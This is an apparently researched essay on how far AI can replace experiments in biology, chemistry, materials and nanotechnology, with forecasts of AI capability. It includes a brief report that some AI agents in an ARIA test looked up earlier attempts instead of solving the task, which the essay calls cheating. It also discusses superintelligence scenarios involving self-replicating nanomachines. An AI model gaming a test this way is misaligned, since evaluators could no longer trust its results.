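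For some products, laboratories can make and test a design within weeks. One example is a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule that causes inflammation. Anthropic had two Claude models design binders for 15 targets, and the companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports working binders for 14 of the targets. For at least four, the best new binder held on at least as tightly as any previously reported.

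eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of one Claude model's binders for a target called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of human entries in an earlier competition. Both figures come from Anthropic. At the human entrants' rate, a laboratory would have to test about 80 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. At Claude's rate, it would have to test six. This is a large gain, but it saves more money than time because a laboratory can test 80 designs side by side. A binder that works is still only a possible starting point for a drug.

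In chemical analysis, AI removed a longer delay. Claude took less than 25 minutes to work out a sample's purity from raw instrument data. Its result was 96.4%, and the contract laboratory had reported 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to analyze such a sample, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Most of the four days must have been spent on something else, such as waiting for a chemist to be free. An AI that is always available can eliminate that kind of delay without being better at chemistry than a chemist.

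Whole genomes are harder to get right. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that two AI models had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses, according to CAS, a chemistry information service. A mixture of these viruses killed strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on.

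This was about the easiest virus they could have chosen. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains that it has a small genome and a simple structure, and that it infects a harmless, fast-growing strain of *E. coli*. The natural version has 11 genes. If each gene in an AI-written genome works independently with the same probability, a success rate of 16 in 300 implies that about 77% of the genes work. At that rate, a genome with 100 genes would work about once in 400 billion attempts. Better models would raise the 77%, and real genes are not independent, but the calculation shows why CAS thinks synthesis and viability are now a bigger barrier than computing. As genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers have to build and test rises much faster than the cost of generating each one.

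### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

AI has saved the most time in searching existing data. In September 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and asked them to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. They used 215.6 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. An expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

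One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA beside a reverse transcriptase gene in a bacteriophage. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which researchers also first noticed as an odd series of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic believed that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying gene as parts of a larger system.

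Human scientists then ran all the experiments. They found that cells produce separate short RNAs from the repeats. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs, and nobody at Anthropic knew what the system does. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" when he told the UN Security Council that it might be a new way to edit genes.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told The New York Times that he found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said its AI had found by itself. Mestre had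 also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

If Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's drafts, its discovery would be much weaker evidence of independent ability. Outsiders can't check whether it did, but a test by Anthropic gives some reason to think it didn't need the drafts. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that seven of Anthropic's models had to describe the system from the DNA alone. The four most capable spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. One model's rate fell to 32% when it received the same DNA in files, along with analysis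 tools, because it often never read a long enough stretch. So a capable model seems able to notice the repeats as long as it reads enough of the DNA.

Whoever deserves the credit, the case supports both sides of the argument over whether thinking or experiments limit progress. One phage genome with the system had been public since September 2021, so for five years the main thing missing was a close look at the data, which AI provided in a day. But finding out what the system does requires experiments, which still go only as fast as people can do them.

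AI can also propose hypotheses faster than experiments can test them. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* describes a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The researchers had spent years answering it by experiment but had not published the answer, and an AI system ranked the correct explanation first among its hypotheses. If they had asked the AI at the start, they might have saved much of that time, but they would still have needed an experiment to learn that the first hypothesis was right.

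### Materials

Automated laboratories can make new compounds quickly, but confirming what they have made is harder. In a November 2023 *Nature* paper, Gerbrand Ceder's group in Berkeley described A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. The group reported that A-Lab tried to make 58 new compounds and succeeded with 41 in 17 days. On the day the paper was published, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make.

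Other chemists soon disputed both claims. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. Ceder replied that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that people could analyse the X-ray data better. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

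MatterGen, a later system that Microsoft published in January 2025, had a similar problem. It designs crystals with properties that the user requests. Its main example was a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The researchers requested a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169 in the compound they made. This was a respectable result for a design method, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was the same as one described in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

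The main obstacle in these cases was reliably identifying the materials, rather than computation or furnace time. Materials science has no equivalent of Lean for this step. An AI system that generates candidates faster than chemists can check them will produce many claims of this kind.

### Drugs

AI has shortened the early stages of drug development far more than the trials. The best-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI systems at the company Insilico Medicine picked the protein to target and designed the molecule. Going from the choice of target to a candidate drug usually takes several years, but for rentosertib it took about 18 months.

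Insilico named its candidate in February 2021 and published the results of its first trial in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. In the trial, 71 patients in China received either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could then breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the margins of error overlap considerably. Larger and longer trials would have to confirm the effect.

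Patients took the drug for only about three months of those four years. The rest of the time went to safety studies, an earlier trial in healthy volunteers, approvals, recruitment and analysis. Regulation and organisation, which people could in principle speed up, therefore slowed rentosertib more than the disease did. The disease will matter more in later trials, because it progresses over years.

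A drug that fails can waste all of this time, so AI could also help by choosing better candidates. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is clearly better than the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, four of ten succeeded, about the same as for other drugs, though ten is too few to rule out an improvement. These figures suggest that AI had got better at designing safe molecules but not noticeably better at predicting which ones would help patients.

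### The trial with 153 novices

An AI without robots could tell people what to do, as in the scenarios that Yudkowsky and Cotra describe. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete several tasks without a teacher. The core sequence was keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others had only the internet.

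Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people less successful. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at the lower rates they found. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

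The partial results were more favourable to AI. About 69% of the people with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the people with AI also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, although the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

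So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, even though such models scored higher than experts on written biology tests. It does not rule out that the models helped. It also provides little evidence about how much models would help trained technicians, who would notice more of an AI's mistakes and whom an AI could hire.

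We also can't tell from the trial what newer models would do. AI systems improved enormously over the following year, at least in mathematics. Some of the novices' difficulties arose because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and newer models probably make fewer such errors. Difficulties with hands-on skills may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. How quickly the novices learned those skills depended on practice, and people would still need some practice even if a better model reduced the amount.

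### Robots outside the laboratory

General-purpose robots have improved quickly, mostly through more and better data. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence announced a model that could control robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household jobs, along with data from other robots and the web. By November 2025, a competitor, Generalist, said it had collected 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects.

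Robots were also becoming more reliable over hours of work. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that, in its own tests, its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The robots had practised these kinds of task and learned from human corrections, so the results show how reliable a robot can become at a job it has trained for, not how well it would do at an arbitrary new one.

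AI performed much worse across many long tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an academic contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The main obstacles are still errors that accumulate over a long task and a shortage of data about handling objects.

The Ginkgo laboratory avoids most of this difficulty. Each of its carts holds a single type of instrument, and a robotic arm moves plates of a standard size between them, so the robots never handle an unfamiliar object. An AI could design a factory for a new product in the same way, if the parts came in standard shapes. Ginkgo's supplies did not come in standard shapes, and people prepared and loaded them by hand.

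## How far calculation can replace experiment

Experiments and supplies took up most of the time in the Ginkgo project. If an AI could calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it, skill at mathematics would be much more directly useful in engineering. An AI that had settled P versus NP would then be more likely to be able to build new machines. But existing data may not determine the result, and the calculation may take too long.

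### When the data fit more than one theory

Suppose two theories disagree about how a new machine will behave, but predict all the existing data equally well. By Bayes' rule, the data then don't change the odds between them, no matter how good the reasoner is. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

The reasoner can still prefer the simpler theory. Solomonoff induction, the formal ideal that Yudkowsky has in mind, assigns a starting probability to every computer program that could have produced the data and halves that probability for each extra bit of program length. A theory whose program is 20 bits shorter than another's therefore starts out about a million times as probable.

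Simplicity is often a good guide, but it can't replace observation. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers looked there and found Neptune. Mercury was also straying slightly, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and the prediction for Mercury was off because of an error in Newton's theory of gravity.

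Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Newton's theory had hardly any errors to correct besides its prediction of Mercury's orbit. An AI that only looked for patterns in the data might have kept Newton's theory and added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks large language models (LLMs) can't invent the kind of physical assumptions that led Einstein to general relativity, although an LLM could plausibly have derived the theory if given those assumptions. The proofs of 2026 don't test this claim, because a proof starts from axioms that people have already chosen.

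### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claimed that three frames of a falling apple would lead a superintelligence to consider general relativity. In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined what those frames could reveal.

If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre shift more than those near its edges, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. Each later frame adds less information, and none shows why the apple speeds up. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

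Filming two apples would not help much. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

With no other forces, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, or about a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers one millimetre. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

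Telling Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is just as hard, since their predictions for a falling apple differ by only about one part in a billion. Astronomers had to use Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun.

titotal also reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory. An AI that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

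Yudkowsky's claim is more modest than the one titotal refutes, since he allows that Newton's theory might rank above general relativity. His claim may be true of a reasoner with enough computing power to consider every short theory, especially if general relativity is no more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the right mathematics, as one of titotal's readers argued. But an engineer has to know which theory to rely on, and three frames of video aren't enough to determine that.

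### Starting with the scientific literature

A real AI would start with general relativity, quantum mechanics and millions of published measurements, and titotal accepts that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the example. So the practical question is whether published measurements already determine how a new device will behave.

For many devices, existing measurements can take the place of new experiments. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, explains in his book *Radical Abundance* that engineers find the strength of a grade of steel by pulling on a sample until it breaks, not by calculating it from the laws of physics. They then use the result to design any number of bridges and cars. One measurement can therefore replace many experiments, provided the new design uses the steel under conditions similar to those of the test.

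A superintelligence might also extract more from old data than people have. Averaging n independent measurements reduces their random error by a factor of √n, so 10,000 measurements that are each off by about 10% can together give an answer accurate to about 0.1%. But if every laboratory used the same impure ingredient, which shifted all the results by 3%, the average would still be off by 3%. An AI could test a correction for this error by using it to predict other published results, but only where relevant results exist.

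Reading about old experiments is also much cheaper than repeating them. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, asked AI agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. This was cheating in the test, though it would be sensible in real research. However, an AI can't look up previous attempts at a machine that nobody has tried to build.

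### What it costs to simulate matter

Where measurements are missing, an AI could try to calculate the answer from the laws of physics. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists knew all the laws needed for chemistry, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. The main difficulty is that electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to track every possible arrangement of all the electrons together.

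Water shows how quickly the number of arrangements grows. A water molecule has ten electrons, five of each spin. A modest description gives them 24 orbitals, which are regions that can each hold one electron of each spin. The five electrons of each spin can be placed in the 24 orbitals in 42,504 ways, so the molecule has 42,504², or about 1.8 billion, arrangements in total.

| Water molecules | Electrons | Arrangements |
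|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 billion |
| 2 | 20 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 30 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

An exact calculation assigns a number to each possible arrangement of the electrons. At eight bytes per number, storing the numbers for two water molecules would take about 340 million one-terabyte disks. Some methods leave out many of the arrangements that barely affect the result, but a drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules, far too many for these methods to handle.

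Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which tracks only how densely the electrons are packed at each point. Its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. If 100 atoms take an hour, 1,000 atoms take about six weeks and 10,000 atoms take 114 years on the same computer. Coupled cluster is more accurate, but in its standard form the computing time grows as the seventh power, so ten times as many atoms take ten million times as long.

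DFT would be exact if anyone knew the correct formula for one of its terms, which covers the subtler effects of electrons on each other. The approximate formulas used instead cause errors that can be larger than the energy differences that matter. Common versions of DFT are often off by 2 to 5 kilocalories per mole in estimating the energy barrier that molecules must overcome to react. At room temperature, lowering a barrier by one kilocalorie per mole makes a reaction about five times as fast.

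Suppose a chemist wants product A, but the same ingredients can also form product B. DFT predicts that A's barrier is 2 kilocalories per mole lower than B's, which implies that 97% of the product will be A. If that prediction favors A by 3 kilocalories per mole too much, B's barrier is actually lower by 1, and 84% of the product will be B. The chemist would learn this from a single experiment.

By the start of 2026, neural networks trained on DFT results could estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than DFT. In 2025 Meta and its research partners released more than 100 million DFT calculations for training such networks. But a network trained this way also reproduces DFT's errors. To reduce those errors, Microsoft trained a network on more accurate calculations to replace the unknown term in DFT. It reported errors of about one kilocalorie per mole for the energies that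 hold small molecules together. That accuracy would have been enough for the chemist above if it extended to reaction barriers and to the molecules involved.

An AI that excelled at proofs and algorithms could probably speed up this progress a lot, and the improved methods could then help engineers in many fields. However, somebody would still have to check whether an approximation is reliable for a new kind of material, by comparing it with measurements or with a more exact calculation. More exact calculations are often possible only for small systems.

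Quantum computers avoid the problem of storing so many arrangements. In principle, 96 quantum bits, or qubits, could represent the electrons in the two water molecules. But existing qubits make errors too often for long calculations, and correcting the errors takes many extra qubits. A standard test case is the metal cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. Published estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to simulate it range from about a hundred thousand to several million. The largest general-purpose quantum processors of 2025 had around a thousand. By 2026 quantum computers had simulated small molecules and simplified models of materials, but had not replaced ordinary computers for designing molecules or materials.

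### Chaos

Even a perfect simulation can give wrong predictions if we don't know the initial conditions exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose, as a rough model of the weather, that an error doubles every two days. It then grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so measuring the initial conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only 20 days, and a million times more accurately by only 40. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this model suggests, because errors in its smallest eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

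More intelligence can't recover details that nobody measured, but an engineer rarely needs them. An aircraft designer has to know the average drag and the strongest gusts, not the path of each eddy. The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable, and designers can add a control system that corrects errors as they appear. So chaos limits forecasts of a particular system's behavior much more than it limits the design of machines.

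### Protein folding

Protein folding shows how far calculation can go when an exact simulation is impractical. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a 100-link chain could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. In 1998 researchers proved that finding the best shape is NP-hard even in a very simplified model with only two types of amino acid, placed on a grid.

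Simulating the process directly is also slow. Many proteins take milliseconds to fold, and a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so it needs about a trillion steps. At one second per step, which is fast for a quantum calculation on even a small protein, the simulation would take about 32,000 years.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein structures in a 2020 competition about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind and its partners later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Kohli (2026), also of Google DeepMind, describes AlphaFold 2 as solving one of the "root node" problems that hold back many other areas of science.

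NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, so it did not prevent this. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are far from a random sample of possible chains.

AlphaFold also learned from known structures in the Protein Data Bank rather than working structures out from the laws of physics. This public archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. Researchers had determined nearly all of them by experiment, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and a single structure could take months or years. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 each, 170,000 structures would have cost $17 billion.

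AlphaFold also uses data from evolution, which has in effect tested different versions of a protein in every surviving species. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other.

AI used the 170,000 measured structures to predict more than a thousand times as many. This is strong evidence that AI can greatly multiply the value of experimental data, but weak evidence that it can do without it. The predictions also vary in quality. AlphaFold was confident about the positions of only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, although many of the others have no fixed position to predict.

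*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that even a superintelligence would need new experiments to build self-replicating nanomachines. In the replies, AlphaFold came up again as a reason for optimism. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 he had expected a superintelligence to predict the structures of perhaps only specially chosen, easy proteins, but a much weaker AI learned to predict those of natural proteins.

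That is a good reason to distrust arguments that a calculation is too hard because nobody knows how to do it. Special cases also matter, because a designer can choose a protein that folds predictably, while a biologist has to predict how whatever protein occurs in nature will fold. This partly explains why so many of the protein binders that Claude designed worked. But nobody has an archive of working nanomachines comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

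### Drexler and Smalley on molecular nanotechnology

Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s and worked out designs in a thesis in 1991. He proposed shrinking factory machinery, such as belts, gears and robot arms, until it could assemble products molecule by molecule. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity and a simple fuel such as propane or natural gas to build objects out of diamond-like materials, with every atom in its intended place. If it could also build copies of itself, there could soon be billions of them.

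Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that such a machine could not work. He thought its "fingers" would be too fat, because a reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, leaving no room for a tool to control each one. He also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because atoms would bond to the tool and would not come off.

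In letters published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions. He cited ribosomes in living cells, which assemble proteins one amino acid at a time, as proof that molecular machines can build things. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make materials such as steel or silicon. He asked what would guide the reactions without water.

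*grey goo is unlikely* mentions the complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it. The complaint seems fair about his fingers argument, but less so about his chemistry argument. Ribosomes prove that precise assembly is possible with soft materials in water, but not with diamond in a vacuum. Some of the post's other objections to self-replicating nanomachines rest on simple physics. For example, a microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, so it couldn't melt its materials the way most 3D printers do.

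In a 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, the US National Research Council accepted that theoretical calculations were possible for nanotechnology-based manufacturing systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the systems' speed, error rates or efficiency, or the best research path to them. It recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experimental demonstrations.

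### The attempt to build with diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal investigates what happened when people tried to build nanofactories. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to assemble diamond mechanically, then make the process programmable, run it in parallel, and use it to build a factory. The group hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

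One of their papers used DFT to study a single step, in which a microscopic tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

1. The tool approaches with the two carbon atoms attached to its tip.
2. It lowers them until they bond to the surface as well. This releases about 3 electronvolts of energy, so it should happen easily.
3. The tool pulls away. This takes about 5 electronvolts, which the pulling can supply, but the atoms may come away with the tool. The calculation found that pulling them off the surface takes about one electronvolt less than leaving them behind.

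Smalley's sticky fingers were a real difficulty for this tool. In a simulation of the atoms' motion, a tip containing germanium failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tip succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal finds this surprising, although a commenter suggested that atomic vibrations could explain it. The difference would matter greatly in a factory, because at a success rate of one in five, ten placements in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

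An experiment could have shown which simulation was right, but only one experimental group joined the project. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface atom by atom, so the team could not have told whether a placement had worked. It moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, nobody in the project ever placed carbon atoms on diamond in this way.

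titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Critics objected that this says little about a superintelligence, and they have a point. titotal discusses AI mainly over the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion. One small, underfunded project is also a poor test of what is possible. Its failure is better evidence about the limits of simulation. About a dozen theoretical papers did not get the project past a practical difficulty in seeing the result, although an AI that had read the literature on diamond surfaces might have noticed this difficulty at the start and chosen silicon.

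An AI could avoid diamond. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins, and several commenters thought engineered bacteria could do much of what people fear from nanomachines. Researchers have already folded DNA into boxes and other shapes, and used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Far more data exists for this route than for diamond machinery. But titotal doubts that biological machines would solve the later problem of building with harder materials. For example, a tool held by a protein could still stick to its cargo.

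### A billion years without experiments

In a discussion below titotal's post, the head of a molecular nanotechnology company wrote that existing software is nowhere near accurate enough to predict the motions needed to assemble diamond, and that developing the technology would take years of laboratory work "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

Another participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with effectively no interesting experiments and only 10³⁰ computer operations in total. He put their chance of designing working nanotechnology at perhaps 40%, and thought a superintelligence could be even more capable. The company head gave them no chance. He compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back, which doesn't get easier with a billion years of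 thought.

The author presented the 40% as an intuition, not as the result of a model. The allowed 10³⁰ operations would take one of today's largest supercomputers about 30,000 years, but they would still be too few to check every arrangement of the electrons in three water molecules once. The team would have to rely on approximations, and their main problem would be finding out which ones to trust.

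They could do that by comparing a fast approximation with a slower, more detailed one on small systems, proving limits on the error, or testing predictions against published data, such as how water absorbs heat. They would need the most detailed simulations only for a few basic parts, and could then use simpler models of how the parts fit together, as chip designers do with transistors. They could also make the parts stiff and leave wide safety margins, so that the design would tolerate moderate errors. The comparison with guessing fingers is therefore too pessimistic. Almost nothing in the literature depends on the number of fingers, but the forces between carbon atoms affect thousands of published measurements.

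The company head's best argument is that many models could fit those measurements and still make different predictions about an unfamiliar surface. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* makes a similar point about parts. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it. Nobody sells tested parts for a diamond nanofactory, so the designer would have to predict how the parts behave as well as how the whole machine does.

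The participant who gave the 40% estimate also thought the same team, given the books of 1900 and plenty of video of the world at that time, could probably reinvent nearly everything invented since. The company head called this hindsight, because we know those inventions work but nobody knows whether a practical route to nanofactories exists.

An AI that could run some experiments would need far less luck than the imaginary team, especially if it first built the parts for which its models' predictions differed most. Nobody in the discussion estimated how many rounds of tests a superintelligence would need.

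## How well people have judged which feats were within reach

Nobody can yet calculate how many experiments a superintelligence would need, so forecasts of what it could build rest on judgement. People have judged which feats were within reach for well over a century, and some recent judgements can now be scored against the results of 2026.

### Forecasts that separate the abilities

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test (judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), adds a physical task, in which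 the system must control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from instructions meant for people.

In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The robot requirement can't explain the whole gap, because the harder question also has a longer Turing test and tougher exams. Both medians were earlier in 2025, at one point October 2026 and April 2030. They moved later while AI was advancing very quickly, perhaps because forecasters came to doubt that anyone would run these exact tests. This makes the dates hard to interpret, even though the questions do separate the abilities.

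Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, separate them more explicitly. To estimate the probability that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, they multiply the probabilities of ten steps.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Good enough algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
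| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The first two steps, which concern software, give 24% on their own.

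The usual objection is that a long chain of cautious guesses drives any estimate towards zero. If each of ten steps really has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. A forecaster who cautiously writes 75% for each step gets less than 6%, about a sixth of the true figure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds, but they reply that their steps allow for many routes and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. They expect a world on course for such AI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. This is the right way to do the calculation, but it requires imagining the earlier successes in enough detail. If AI already learned faster than people and cost little to run, it could help design the robots and plan the factories, so someone like Cotra would put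 those two steps much higher. Raising both to 90% would still lift the total only to 1.2%. The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than either of those steps does.

Their estimate also doesn't apply to a single machine. They excluded one-off feats, such as designing deadly nanorobots, because an AI that needs to do something only once can do it at a high cost.

Robot production has at least started well. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, annual output would pass 100 million in a little over six years. Growth rarely continues at its initial pace for so long, and production figures don't measure how many robots can do useful work.

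### Mathematics came sooner than most people expected

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when various tasks would become feasible (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. About 250 researchers answered for each task.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance | Position in early December 2026 |
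|---|---|---|
| Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | No known robot can do it |
| Proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2045 | Done |
| Solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done, though a mathematician guided the Riemann proof |

The researchers' forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium problem was about 24 years too late. This alone doesn't prove that they were unreasonable, because if the chance of success is the same every year, a median of 27 years implies a 7% chance of success within the first three. It is more revealing that they got the order wrong. They expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a famous open problem, but AI solved the problem first.

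They were also asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. "Computer and mathematical" jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers.

The surveyed researchers also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ, but one possibility they mention is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task". A later round in December 2024, with 1,580 researchers, gave 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

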